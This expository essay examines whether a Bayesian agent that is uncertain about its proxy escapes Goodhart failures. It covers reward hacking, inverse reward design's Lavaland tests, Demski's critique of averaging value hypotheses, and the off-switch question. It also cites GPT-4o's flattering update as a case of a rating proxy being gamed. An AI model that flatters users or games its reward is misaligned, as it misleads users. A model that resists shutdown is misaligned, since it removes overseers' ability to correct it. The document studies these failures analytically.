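# Whether a Bayesian agent uncertain about its proxy can avoid Goodhart failures

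## The proposal to cure Goodhart failures with uncertainty

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower remark about statistical regularities and monetary policy in 1975. In AI research, the law describes a hazard that arises because designers cannot write down everything people value. They give the system a simpler quantity to maximise, and it may raise that quantity in ways that harm what the quantity was meant to represent. One proposed cure is to make the system uncertain about its goal. It would assign probabilities to what people might want and choose whatever does best on average across those possibilities. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this removes.

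A version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows the hazard on a small scale. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and judged that its changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (highlighted in Willison, 2025). The ratings did carry information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a user can like an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Similar ratings had also misled OpenAI before the launch. Some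 testers found the model slightly "off", according to DeepLearning.AI's report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but favourable user evaluations in trials persuaded OpenAI to launch it anyway.

### The terms, with a small example

The thumbs-up count was a proxy, a function or measure that someone optimises in place of true utility. True utility is the function that ranks outcomes by what the people concerned actually value, if such a function exists. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) lists test scores, step counts and gross domestic product as everyday proxies for education, health and welfare, respectively.

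A Goodhart failure occurs when optimising a proxy yields less true utility than the proxy score indicated, or leaves matters worse than before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition of reward hacking, taken from Skalse and colleagues, that covers only cases where optimising an imperfect proxy lowers expected true reward. Either disappointment or harm can occur without the other. For example, an executive who learns to discount every consultant's forecast by a fifth will be disappointed less often but may still pick the same bad project.

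Neth gives a toy case. Suppose people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Both start at 3, for a true utility of 6. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone tells the agent to maximise x alone as a proxy. The agent raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, which lowers true utility to about 4.25.

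Neth mostly leaves uncertainty out of the model, but it can be added in one step. Suppose the agent's hypothesis class contains two value hypotheses, or candidates for true utility: "only happiness counts" and "happiness and beauty count equally". Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, gives the second a probability of 1/10. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, which here is x + 0.1y. Now a person says that beauty matters. The agent assumes that people are nine times as likely to say this if beauty matters to them as if it doesn't. This assumption is its observation model, which describes how human words, choices or ratings depend on true utility.

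The agent updates on the remark by conditionalization. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the remark would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives its posterior. The weights 1/10 × 9 and 9/10 × 1 are equal, so "both count" now has a probability of 1/2, and the agent maximises x + 0.5y. This table shows what the agent does at each level of belief (figures are rounded, so the last digits may not add up exactly).

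| Probability that beauty counts | Happiness chosen | Beauty chosen | True utility if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the proxy alone) | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At even odds, the agent comes close to the best attainable result without learning what people want. At one in ten, it does better than the agent that follows the proxy but still leaves the world below its starting value of 6.

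### Four ways in which a proxy fails

The toy agent fails because its proxy leaves something out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures into four categories by the mechanism that breaks the link between proxy and goal. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on these categories in its account of reward hacking.

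Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest proxy scores also selects for large positive errors, so the goal's true value predictably falls short of the score.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world into states where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds what it can withstand.

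Causal Goodhart happens when the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who alters grades raises the grades and teaches nobody anything.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals who exploits the choice of proxy. The standard example, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

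### What the proposal claims

Proponents accept all of this, but they think the agent's first mistake is to treat the proxy as the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the reward function a designer writes down is an observation about what the designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in the context in which it was written. A high proxy score is then evidence that an option is good, but that evidence may be very weak outside the conditions the designer had in mind.

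An agent that reasons this way computes a posterior over value hypotheses and picks the option with the highest expected true utility. If its probabilities are right, the options it values at 10 have an average true utility of 10, and this holds both for the options it picks and for those it rejects. The agent has already accounted for the evidence that made an option look good, so choosing that option gives it no new reason to lower its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) made the corresponding point in decision analysis, where the goal is known and only the estimates are noisy. Taking the highest estimate at face value leads to disappointment on average, and standard Bayesian methods can correct for this. The proposal applies the same remedy to uncertainty about the goal itself.

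Defenders of the proposal argue that the unreliability of extreme scores and the risk of people gaming the measure are facts about how the proxy relates to true utility, and so belong in the agent's probabilities rather than in a separate rule. They argue that an agent with these facts in its probabilities would discount extreme or gameable scores as far as the evidence warrants, and that any further discount would lower expected value. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who has defended the idea for years, concluded that if an agent accounts for uncertainty in this way, and "if we do this well, there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all."

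Abram Demski, his main critic, accepts a conditional version. If true utility is drawn from the agent's distribution, and the distribution also covers everything that can count as evidence, then maximising the expectation is the best strategy and every kind of Goodhart failure goes away. Demski (2019) points out in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this condition is demanding, because it assumes that someone has already modelled the extreme cases correctly and allowed for the adversaries. He also doubts that averaging helps in principle, since a mixture of imperfect value hypotheses is another imperfect function to optimise.

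### Three claims that need separate support

Discussions of the proposal often slide between three claims.

One claim is that an ideal Bayesian does as well as its information allows. This is close to true by definition, since no other way of choosing has a higher expected utility, given the agent's probabilities and unlimited computation. But that expected utility is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. The agent in the table that gives beauty one chance in ten of counting raises expected utility, by its own calculation, from 3.3 to about 4.27. If both qualities count, it has lowered true utility from 6 to 5.05, because its information was poor even though its reasoning was correct.

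Theorems about ideal Bayesian agents do not show that an agent someone can build will avoid disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds where the designer had specified a reward with grass and dirt in mind and the robot later met lava. They approximated the posterior because computing it exactly would have meant summing over every reward function the designer might have written and solving a planning problem for each, which was intractable. They also combined the posterior with risk-averse planning, which penalises uncertain outcomes, so the robot's avoidance of lava is not evidence that maximising expected value alone would work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also goes beyond averaging, by training an agent against a whole set of plausible proxies, those that stay sufficiently correlated with the true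 reward. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues more generally that Bayesian remedies for noisy estimates are often unrealistic and that it is a mistake to force all uncertainty into precise probabilities.

The remaining claim is that an uncertain agent keeps accepting human correction. Whether it does depends on what it expects to learn from the human. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, a model in which a robot decides whether to let a person turn it off. An ideal Bayesian that has become confident about its goal may see nothing to gain by asking, even if its confidence is misplaced, so the first claim can hold while this one fails. This matters for one remedy that Neth considers, which is to let a system maximise a proxy until things start to get worse and then switch it off. Neth notes that this plan assumes the system will let itself be switched off.

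### The exchange in dates

The argument developed largely on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* brought Smith and Winkler's remedy to the forum in September 2011. Armstrong published *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* in 2018, Demski replied to his line of argument in June 2019, and Armstrong defended it again in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* in July 2021.

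### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal needs a correct prior, an adequate hypothesis class, a correct observation model and accurate computation.

The guarantee that chosen options are worth, on average, what the agent expects holds only if the prior matches the process that produced the goal and the evidence. Demski finds the idea of an objectively correct prior odd, especially for a Bayesian, who usually treats a prior as somebody's opinion. Without a correct prior, an agent can repeatedly overestimate the value of its options, even after updating on every past case. Such an agent is not calibrated, meaning that its estimates differ systematically from the actual averages, and Bayesian updating does not in general guarantee calibration. Plentiful evidence can correct for a bad prior when the other conditions hold, but the agent may have to act before that evidence arrives.

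A common fallback is realizability, the weaker assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses in the class. If the toy agent had never considered beauty, no remark about beauty could have helped, because conditionalization cannot raise a probability of zero. Demski doubts that a real agent can satisfy even this assumption, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution it can write down. Replying in the comments, Armstrong fully agreed that the proposal needs realizability and suggested a way to secure it. He would define the desired utility as the output of a specified procedure that constructs it from human preferences, so that it belongs to the class by definition, provided the class is enormous. Demski was unsure about this, partly because humans may not have a utility function.

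The toy agent's update also depended on its factor of nine. If people praise beauty out of politeness, whatever they value, the right factor is one, and the remark should have left the probability at 1/10. More data does not necessarily correct such an error. An agent that assumes users reward accuracy, when they actually reward flattery, can become more confident in the wrong hypothesis with every rating. Misspecification is an error in the prior, the hypothesis class or the observation model that updating alone does not fix.

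The toy problem, with two hypotheses and two quantities, is small enough to solve by hand. A practical agent has to approximate both its posterior and the expected value of each option. Because it then picks the option with the highest computed value, it is more likely to pick one whose value the approximation overstates.

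## Treating the proxy as evidence about the goal

The optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described, is regressional Goodhart in a setting where the goal is known. When an analyst recommends the project with the highest estimate, the project falls short of that estimate on average.

Three options are enough to produce this disappointment. Suppose all three are worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 such options, the average disappointment rises to about 2. It falls when the options differ in value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate, but it falls more slowly than the original article indicated. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to a simulation error.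 When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best of three options 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, compared with the 0.22 originally reported.

Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse with a hierarchical Bayesian model. One level describes how true values vary across options, and another describes how estimates vary around those values. The analyst treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and infers the true value from it. When the goal itself is uncertain, the proxy score is treated as a noisy measurement of true utility.

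### Why the chosen option does not disappoint on average

Write U for the full list of proxy scores and V(a) for the true utility of option a. A Bayesian agent values each option at m(a) = E[V(a) | U], its expected true utility given every score the agent has seen, and picks the option a* with the highest value. For any given list of scores, a* is one particular option, and its expected true utility given those scores is m(a*) by definition. Averaging over all the lists of scores that could have turned up gives

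E[V(a*)] = E[m(a*)].

The left side is what the agent gets on average, and the right side is what it expected to get. The argument doesn't depend on the number of options, so the equality holds however many there are. It also holds for any other rule that picks an option from the scores alone, even one that picks the worst-scoring option.

If a proxy is unbiased, the scores of options with a given true utility average out to that utility. A naive agent relies on this average when it takes scores at face value. But it has to infer utilities from scores, so it needs the average true utility among options with a given score, and for the highest scores this is usually lower than the score. *AISC team report*, which a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme published in 2023, derives both results and concludes that Bayes beats Goodhart "in this sense".

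The argument requires the choice to depend only on evidence the agent has taken into account. Suppose a salesman who knows the true utilities decides which options to show the agent. His selection gives the agent information that isn't in the scores, and the agent keeps the guarantee only if it also models the salesman.

### An example with normal noise

Suppose that true utility is normally distributed across options with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy adds independent normal noise with the same mean and variance. If an option's proxy score is u, Bayes' rule says that the posterior density of its true utility v is proportional to the prior density of v times the density of the noise u − v. This product is proportional to exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/2). As a function of v, it is proportional to exp(−(v − u/2)²), so the posterior is normal with mean u/2 and variance 1/2. The agent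 should therefore expect the option's true utility to be half its score.

If the agent searches 1,000 options, the top score averages about 4.6, because the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the highest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. A naive agent expects to get 4.6, while a Bayesian agent expects 2.3, which is what it gets on average. The table gives the averages for other search sizes.

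| Options searched | What the naive agent expects | What the Bayesian expects | What either agent gets | Best true utility on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so both agents pick the same option and get the same result. In this simple case, the Bayesian correction removes the disappointment without improving the choice, and more search helps both agents.

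The correction can change the choice when the agent can compare the winner with an option whose value it already knows. If a familiar option is known to be worth 3, the naive agent gives it up for one that scores 4.6 but delivers 2.3 on average, while the Bayesian keeps it. The choice can also change when the proxy is noisier for some options than for others. With noise of variance 1, an option that scores 3 has an expected utility of 1.5. With noise of variance 9, the expected utility is only a tenth of the score, so an option that scores 6 has an expected utility of 0.6. The Bayesian therefore prefers the first option, while the naive agent prefers the second because its score is higher.

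The halving rule is specific to this example. *Updating Toward the Signal* shows that the posterior mean need not lie between the prior mean and the observed signal. If the distributions are unrestricted, any combination of these three numbers can occur.

A very high proxy score can imply lower expected utility than a moderate one. Suppose the proxy is a sensor that malfunctions on 1 option in 100. Its noise has a standard deviation of 10 on those options and 0.5 on the rest. If true utility again has mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 2 implies an expected utility of about 1.6 and a score of 4 implies about 2.0. A score of 6 implies only about 0.06, because a malfunction is by far the most likely explanation. *AISC team report* found the same pattern in simulations where the size of the error varied randomly between options. Expected true utility fell back towards the prior mean at very high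 scores, so the best choice had a moderate score.

This is the Bayesian reply to extremal Goodhart. An agent that misjudges the noise in its proxy loses this protection, and searching harder makes its errors worse.

### Inverse reward design

In these examples, someone has told the agent how the proxy relates to true utility. Inverse reward design tries to derive that relation from how people write reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer chooses a proxy because it makes a robot behave well in a training environment. The robot knows that environment, so it can infer which true rewards would have made that choice sensible.

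A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, and the method describes it by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. A reward function gives each feature a weight. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, p the proxy weights that the designer chose, and φ(p) the average features of the behaviour that p produces in training. The observation model is

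P(p | w) = exp(β w·φ(p)) / Z(w).

w·φ(p) is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were the true reward. A higher β means the robot assumes the designer is more skilled. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ(q)) over every proxy q the designer could have written, so that the probabilities add up to one. The robot then conditions on the proxy to get the posterior.

A small example shows why Z(w) matters. In training, the robot can reach its target by crossing two cells of grass or by taking a dirt path with three extra steps, each with a penalty of 1. Each grass cell has a penalty of 2 under one value hypothesis and none under the other. The designer can write a proxy that sends the robot across the grass or one that sends it along the path, and chooses the second.

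The dirt path has a penalty of 3 under both hypotheses, so the top line of the formula is the same for each. The probabilities differ because the option the designer rejected, crossing the grass, has a penalty of 4 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. With β = 1, the designer would choose the detour with probability 0.73 if grass is harmful and 0.05 if it is harmless. Starting from even odds, the robot should now be about 94% sure that grass is harmful.

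With two proxies, Z(w) is a sum of two terms, but for a realistic set of proxies the sum is intractable, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One estimates Z(w) from a sample of proxies. The other sums over possible trajectories. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then updates as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

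Then the robot meets lava, which was absent from the training map. No proxy could have led it across lava there, so the lava weight in w has no effect on P(p | w). The designer's choice of proxy therefore provides no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The main advantage over a literal reading is that the robot does not treat the proxy's lava weight, perhaps zero, as an instruction.

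### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their tests in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, using a robot that optimised the proxy literally as the baseline.

In two versions of the task, the robot had a ready-made feature for each kind of terrain. The first version tested for side effects by leaving lava out of training. The second imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. In these simple versions, the robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava, and the literal robot did not.

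The other two versions were harder because the robot had no feature for lava. It saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains, and the results were close to those of the simple versions. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did much worse in this version because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

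These tests were small and used only a simulated designer, and the error model left out systematic mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method needs realizability, meaning that some reward function the robot can represent must at least approximately match what the designer wants. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a linear reward on those values would probably not capture what the designer wants.

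### Why the robot planned for the worst case

The posterior alone does not keep the robot off the lava. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and crossing one lava cell would save two steps. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses, just as it would if it took literally a proxy that gives lava a weight of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, so it would make no use of the uncertainty they had worked to obtain.

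They therefore sampled reward functions from the posterior and had the robot maximise its reward under the worst of them. In the example, crossing would be worth −8 in the worst case, so the robot goes round. The same rule would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, a limitation they acknowledge.

The worst-case rule required two further choices that both substantially affected the results. One was whether to find the worst reward function for the whole route or for each step. Finding it separately for each step worked much better, probably because no single sampled function then had to be the worst for every kind of terrain.

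The other choice was a reference point. Adding the same features to every option doesn't change which one an expected-reward planner picks, but it can change which one has the best worst case. If the designer happens to give one action a value of zero for every feature, the robot takes that action unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward function. The best reference point in the tests was the robot's average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

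The agent needed to plan for the worst case because averaging alone did not make it cautious. A defender of averaging can blame the prior. People usually expect strange terrain to be dangerous more often than wonderful, and a prior with lava weights of −10, 0 and 0 would make the expected-reward planner go around the lava too. This answer is reasonable, but it requires someone to supply the right average for things absent from training, which the designer's choice of proxy cannot do.

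### Follow-up work

Collecting more evidence can reduce the need for caution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments. The method treats the proxies as independent given the true reward, so the robot can multiply their likelihoods. The robot then plans with the posterior mean, which is more defensible here than in Lavaland because one environment can determine a reward weight that another leaves uncertain. If a feature is absent from all the training environments, its weight still keeps its prior mean.

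*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same kind of inference to learn from the designer's answers to a series of questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with risk-averse planning, which favours actions whose reward varies little across the posterior.

More recent work has mostly continued to add some form of caution to the proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the agent's training updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. This differs from Bayes' rule, which lowers an estimate when the evidence suggests that it is too high, but not when it is just as likely to be too low. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* has a version of the lava problem. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated in the situations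 that an existing reference policy visits. Elsewhere the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the paper's guarantee covers only policies that stay in those situations.

### What a correct prior has to be

The prior must match the process behind the goal and the evidence closely enough for the agent to estimate average utility correctly. For any evidence the agent might see and any option it might then choose, its estimate of that option's utility must equal the option's average true utility across all the cases in which that evidence would arise. The agent can be wrong about other things, such as the spread around that average.

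The evidence has to include what the agent knows about its environment. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show what can happen when the proxy is fixed before a highly capable agent learns how its environment works. They call a proxy reward coherent if it equals the expected true reward given the proxy itself, as a Bayesian estimate does. Even with a coherent proxy, the agent does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward.

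Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. Their bound then requires about 2.3 million bits. The bound assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would often still be too large to meet.

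This agent need not be disappointed, because with a coherent proxy that carries little information, it expects a poor result and gets one. Its mistake is to overlook evidence about which outcomes are acceptable. In the model, ordinary behaviour tends to lead to acceptable outcomes, so an outcome is more likely to be acceptable if an ordinary policy would lead to it. An agent with correct probabilities that used this evidence would do at least as well on average as the ignorant policy, because it could always choose that policy. Marklund and colleagues list learning about the designer's wishes from the environment as a possible remedy, but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe.

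The guarantee also holds only on average. In the normal example, an option whose true utility is 3 receives an average score of 3 and an average estimate of 1.5. The Bayesian underestimates this option, and overestimates of other options balance the error. Likewise, the guarantee averages over all the goals that the prior describes and can fail for any one of them. People who build a single agent for a single set of human values may care only about their own case.

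A prior can be wrong even if it spreads probability widely. *When Ignorance is Bliss* finds that updating on a small sample from a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to favour no hypothesis, can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the data. *AISC team report* suggests that the prior would have to include everything the designers know about where the proxy might fail, including rules such as "don't kill people". Its contributors say they are still confused about what exactly makes a prior correct.

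When there are many similar cases, a prior can come from data. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) estimate one for online experiments at Meta, where trials tend to overestimate the effects of the changes that look best. Their method adjusts the correction for each experiment, and it reduced the bias in simulations and in tests at the company. Even in this setting, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) caution in an earlier version that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when people select the winners. The designer of a robot that meets lava for the first time has no similar set of past cases for estimating a prior.

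## An average of value hypotheses is itself one utility function

Even with a sensible prior, an agent that maximises expected utility uses its probabilities only as weights in a sum, and that sum is an ordinary utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this in Lavaland, but the result is general and can be proved in one line.

Call the value hypotheses U₁ to Uₙ and their probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Assume that these probabilities are fixed, and that the agent's forecast of what an action a will lead to is the same whichever hypothesis is true. Then

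p₁E[U₁ | a] + … + pₙE[Uₙ | a] = E[p₁U₁ + … + pₙUₙ | a],

because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum. The left side is the expected utility of the action across all the hypotheses. The right side is its expected value under a single function, the mixture. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove the version for reward functions and credit it to Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which showed how to derive a probability distribution over rewards from an expert's behaviour.

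At even odds, the toy agent that was unsure about beauty maximised x + 0.5y. An agent with no doubts that is told to maximise x + 0.5y will make the same choice.

### Why would the average be safe?

This leads to Demski's main question in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*: if every nearly right function is unsafe to optimise hard, why would their average be safe? He considers two answers. First, the average may be closer to the truth than a single hypothesis and so withstand more optimisation before it fails. Demski regards this as a difference of degree and suspects that the average would still fail about as badly if optimised hard enough. Second, the average may favour plans that hedge, since a plan scores lower if it is terrible under any one hypothesis. He thinks this incentive is fairly weak, because moderate gains under many other hypotheses can outweigh the loss.

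Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.4 to the true hypothesis and 0.3 to each of two wrong ones. Plan X is worth 8 under all three. Plan Y is worth 0 under the true hypothesis and 14 under each of the wrong ones. The average for X is 8 and for Y is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the agent picks Y and gets a true utility of 0. An agent that followed its most probable hypothesis would have picked X.

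The uncertain agent chose correctly given its own probabilities. The guarantee against disappointment still holds, but only on average across possible goals. In this case, people get nothing from a plan the agent valued at 8.4.

In the comments on Demski's post, a defender of uncertainty asked how a capable agent could settle on a plan that people would hate, since it would surely have to rule out every hypothesis under which the plan is bad first. Demski replied that the agent can keep those hypotheses and still choose the plan if other hypotheses outweigh them. This happens with plan Y, where the true hypothesis is the most probable of the three but is outweighed 0.6 to 0.4.

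### How much weight protects the true function

Demski points out that a hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, so a respectable prior probability does not make the true hypothesis safe. A weight of 0.4, for example, does not reserve 40% of the resources for the true function. On his first analysis, only a weight above one half guarantees it any consideration.

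That figure assumes that the functions have equal ranges. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10 over the available plans, and the true one has weight w. The best plan for people then has an average of at least 10w, while a plan worthless to them can average at most 10(1 − w). If w is more than one half, the agent cannot choose a worthless plan. By the same arithmetic, the plan it chooses has a true utility of at least 3.3 when w is 0.6 and at least 7.5 when w is 0.8. When w is one half or less, this minimum is zero.

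The one-half threshold changes when the hypotheses have different ranges. If the wrong hypotheses run from 0 to 100 and the true one still runs from 0 to 10, a plan that is worthless under the true hypothesis can average 100(1 − w), where w is the true hypothesis's weight. That weight must then be above 10/11 to be safe. Armstrong objected that the one-half rule also treats true utility as roughly linear in resources, and that people's losses are likely to be limited if their utility falls steeply when something important runs out.

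These are worst cases, and Demski expects real cases to be less severe. The leading hypotheses gained their weight by fitting the same human intuitions or predicting the same behaviour, so they should overlap, which makes it harder to satisfy some of them while completely failing another. Suppose that each wrong hypothesis is half true utility and half some other quantity, and that plan Y's 14 points came entirely from the other quantity. Y is then worth only 7 under the wrong hypotheses and averages 4.2. If X still scores 8 under every hypothesis, the agent picks X. With overlap, a plan with no true utility needs more of the other quantity to win, but 27 points would still be enough to beat X.

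How much averaging helps depends on where the hypotheses agree. Demski expects them to agree closely about plans similar to those people have given feedback on, and to differ much more about unfamiliar ones. There are far more unfamiliar plans, so some may score higher on average than any familiar plan while scoring very low under one plausible hypothesis. He finds the overlap argument promising but not quite strong enough. He also doesn't accept that such plans are improbable, because nobody has shown what highly optimised plans tend to look like.

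### Paperclips and staples

An example in the comments shows that averaging value hypotheses may do little to make an agent compromise. An agent considers it equally likely that only paperclips matter and that only staples matter. Suppose it has 100 units of wire, and either product takes one unit. A hundred paperclips are worth 100 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, for an average of 50. A hundred staples also average 50, and so does any split between the two. If the odds shift to 51 to 49 in favour of paperclips, the agent makes only paperclips.

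The agent might instead invent a "stapleclip" that counts as both. If a stapleclip takes 1.5 units of wire, the agent can make about 67, which are worth 67 under either hypothesis, so it compromises. If a stapleclip takes 2.5 units, it can make only 40, and gambling all the wire on one product is better. Whether the agent compromises depends on how much wire a stapleclip takes, which the agent's uncertainty does not determine.

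Another commenter replied that real hypotheses about human values are more closely related than paperclips and staples. Suppose the agent is unsure whether people want endorphins or a satisfying life. A satisfying life also produces endorphins, so it scores under both hypotheses, while rats on drugs score under only one. In general, if an agent is unsure which measure causes what people want and which is a side effect, bringing about the real cause will tend to raise all the measures. This is a good reason to expect some protection against causal Goodhart, but only if satisfying lives produce nearly as many endorphins as the alternatives do. The commenter conceded that with a goal as wrong as endorphins, the agent would still probably fill half the universe with drugged rats.

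### Probabilities do not supply a common unit

All these averages assume that a point under one hypothesis is worth the same as a point under another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) examine this assumption in *Moral Uncertainty* for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. A theory that ranks all options consistently, including gambles, determines how large its differences in value are relative to each other, but not the size of the unit. Multiplying all its values by 2, or adding 5 to each, gives a function that represents the same theory.

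Adding a constant to one hypothesis changes every plan's average by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. Multiplying one hypothesis by a positive constant can reverse the choice. If the true hypothesis in the earlier example uses a unit half as large, X is worth 16 under it and Y is still worth 0. The average for X rises to 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 8 = 11.2, against 8.4 for Y, so the agent now picks X, even though the probabilities and each hypothesis's ranking of plans are unchanged. Multiplying the true hypothesis by any number greater than 1.125 has the same effect.

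Using something the hypotheses agree about to set a common unit can fail, as MacAskill and colleagues show with two theories of welfare. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose wellbeing is years lived, and the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total before adding. Both theories imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, which may seem to provide a shared unit. But the exchange rate between the theories depends on whose life is used to compare them. If a drug adds nine years to the life of someone aged 16, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. For someone aged 64, the gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units (their book rounds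 this to 18).

Inverse reward design has a common unit, but it depends on an assumption about the designer's skill. The observation model multiplies the true reward weights w by a skill parameter β, so doubling w and halving β leaves every predicted probability the same. The designer's choices can therefore determine the size of w only if the robot already knows β. A robot that uses one β for every hypothesis assumes that the designer would be equally good at expressing any of the goals, measured in the robot's own units.

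### When a hypothesis with a tiny probability dominates

If there is no limit on how much the stakes can differ between hypotheses, a very improbable hypothesis can determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent in the earlier example gives a fourth hypothesis a probability of 0.001 and scales the probabilities of the other three down slightly. Plan Z is worth nothing under the original three hypotheses and 10,000 under the new one. Its average value is 10, which beats both X and Y, although the agent is 99.9% sure that Z is worthless.

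Infinite stakes make this worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true, but gives a small probability to an absolutist theory on which no consequences can justify a lie. If absolutism makes a lie infinitely bad, then the average value of lying is minus infinity for any probability of absolutism above zero. Doug should presumably also give some small probability to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely bad. Then neither option has a usable average, so the rule cannot rank them.

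Setting such probabilities to zero would remove the problem, but then no evidence could raise them, and MacAskill and colleagues think absolutism has had too many serious defenders to be ruled out this way. They say that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts rather than values, such as whether there is a heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. The standard response is to cap how good or bad an option can be, but they say this also has severe problems, including bizarre recommendations close to the cap.

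They also suggest reading absolutism as a ranking without quantities, which keeps infinite values out of the average. But a ranking alone cannot contribute to an expected value, so this reading would need a different rule for combining hypotheses.

### Normalising by range or by variance

When hypotheses have no common unit, the agent can impose one by rescaling them. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. The next table applies this rule to an example from *Moral Uncertainty* with two equally probable theories.

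| Option | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 | Average at face value | Average with equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 |

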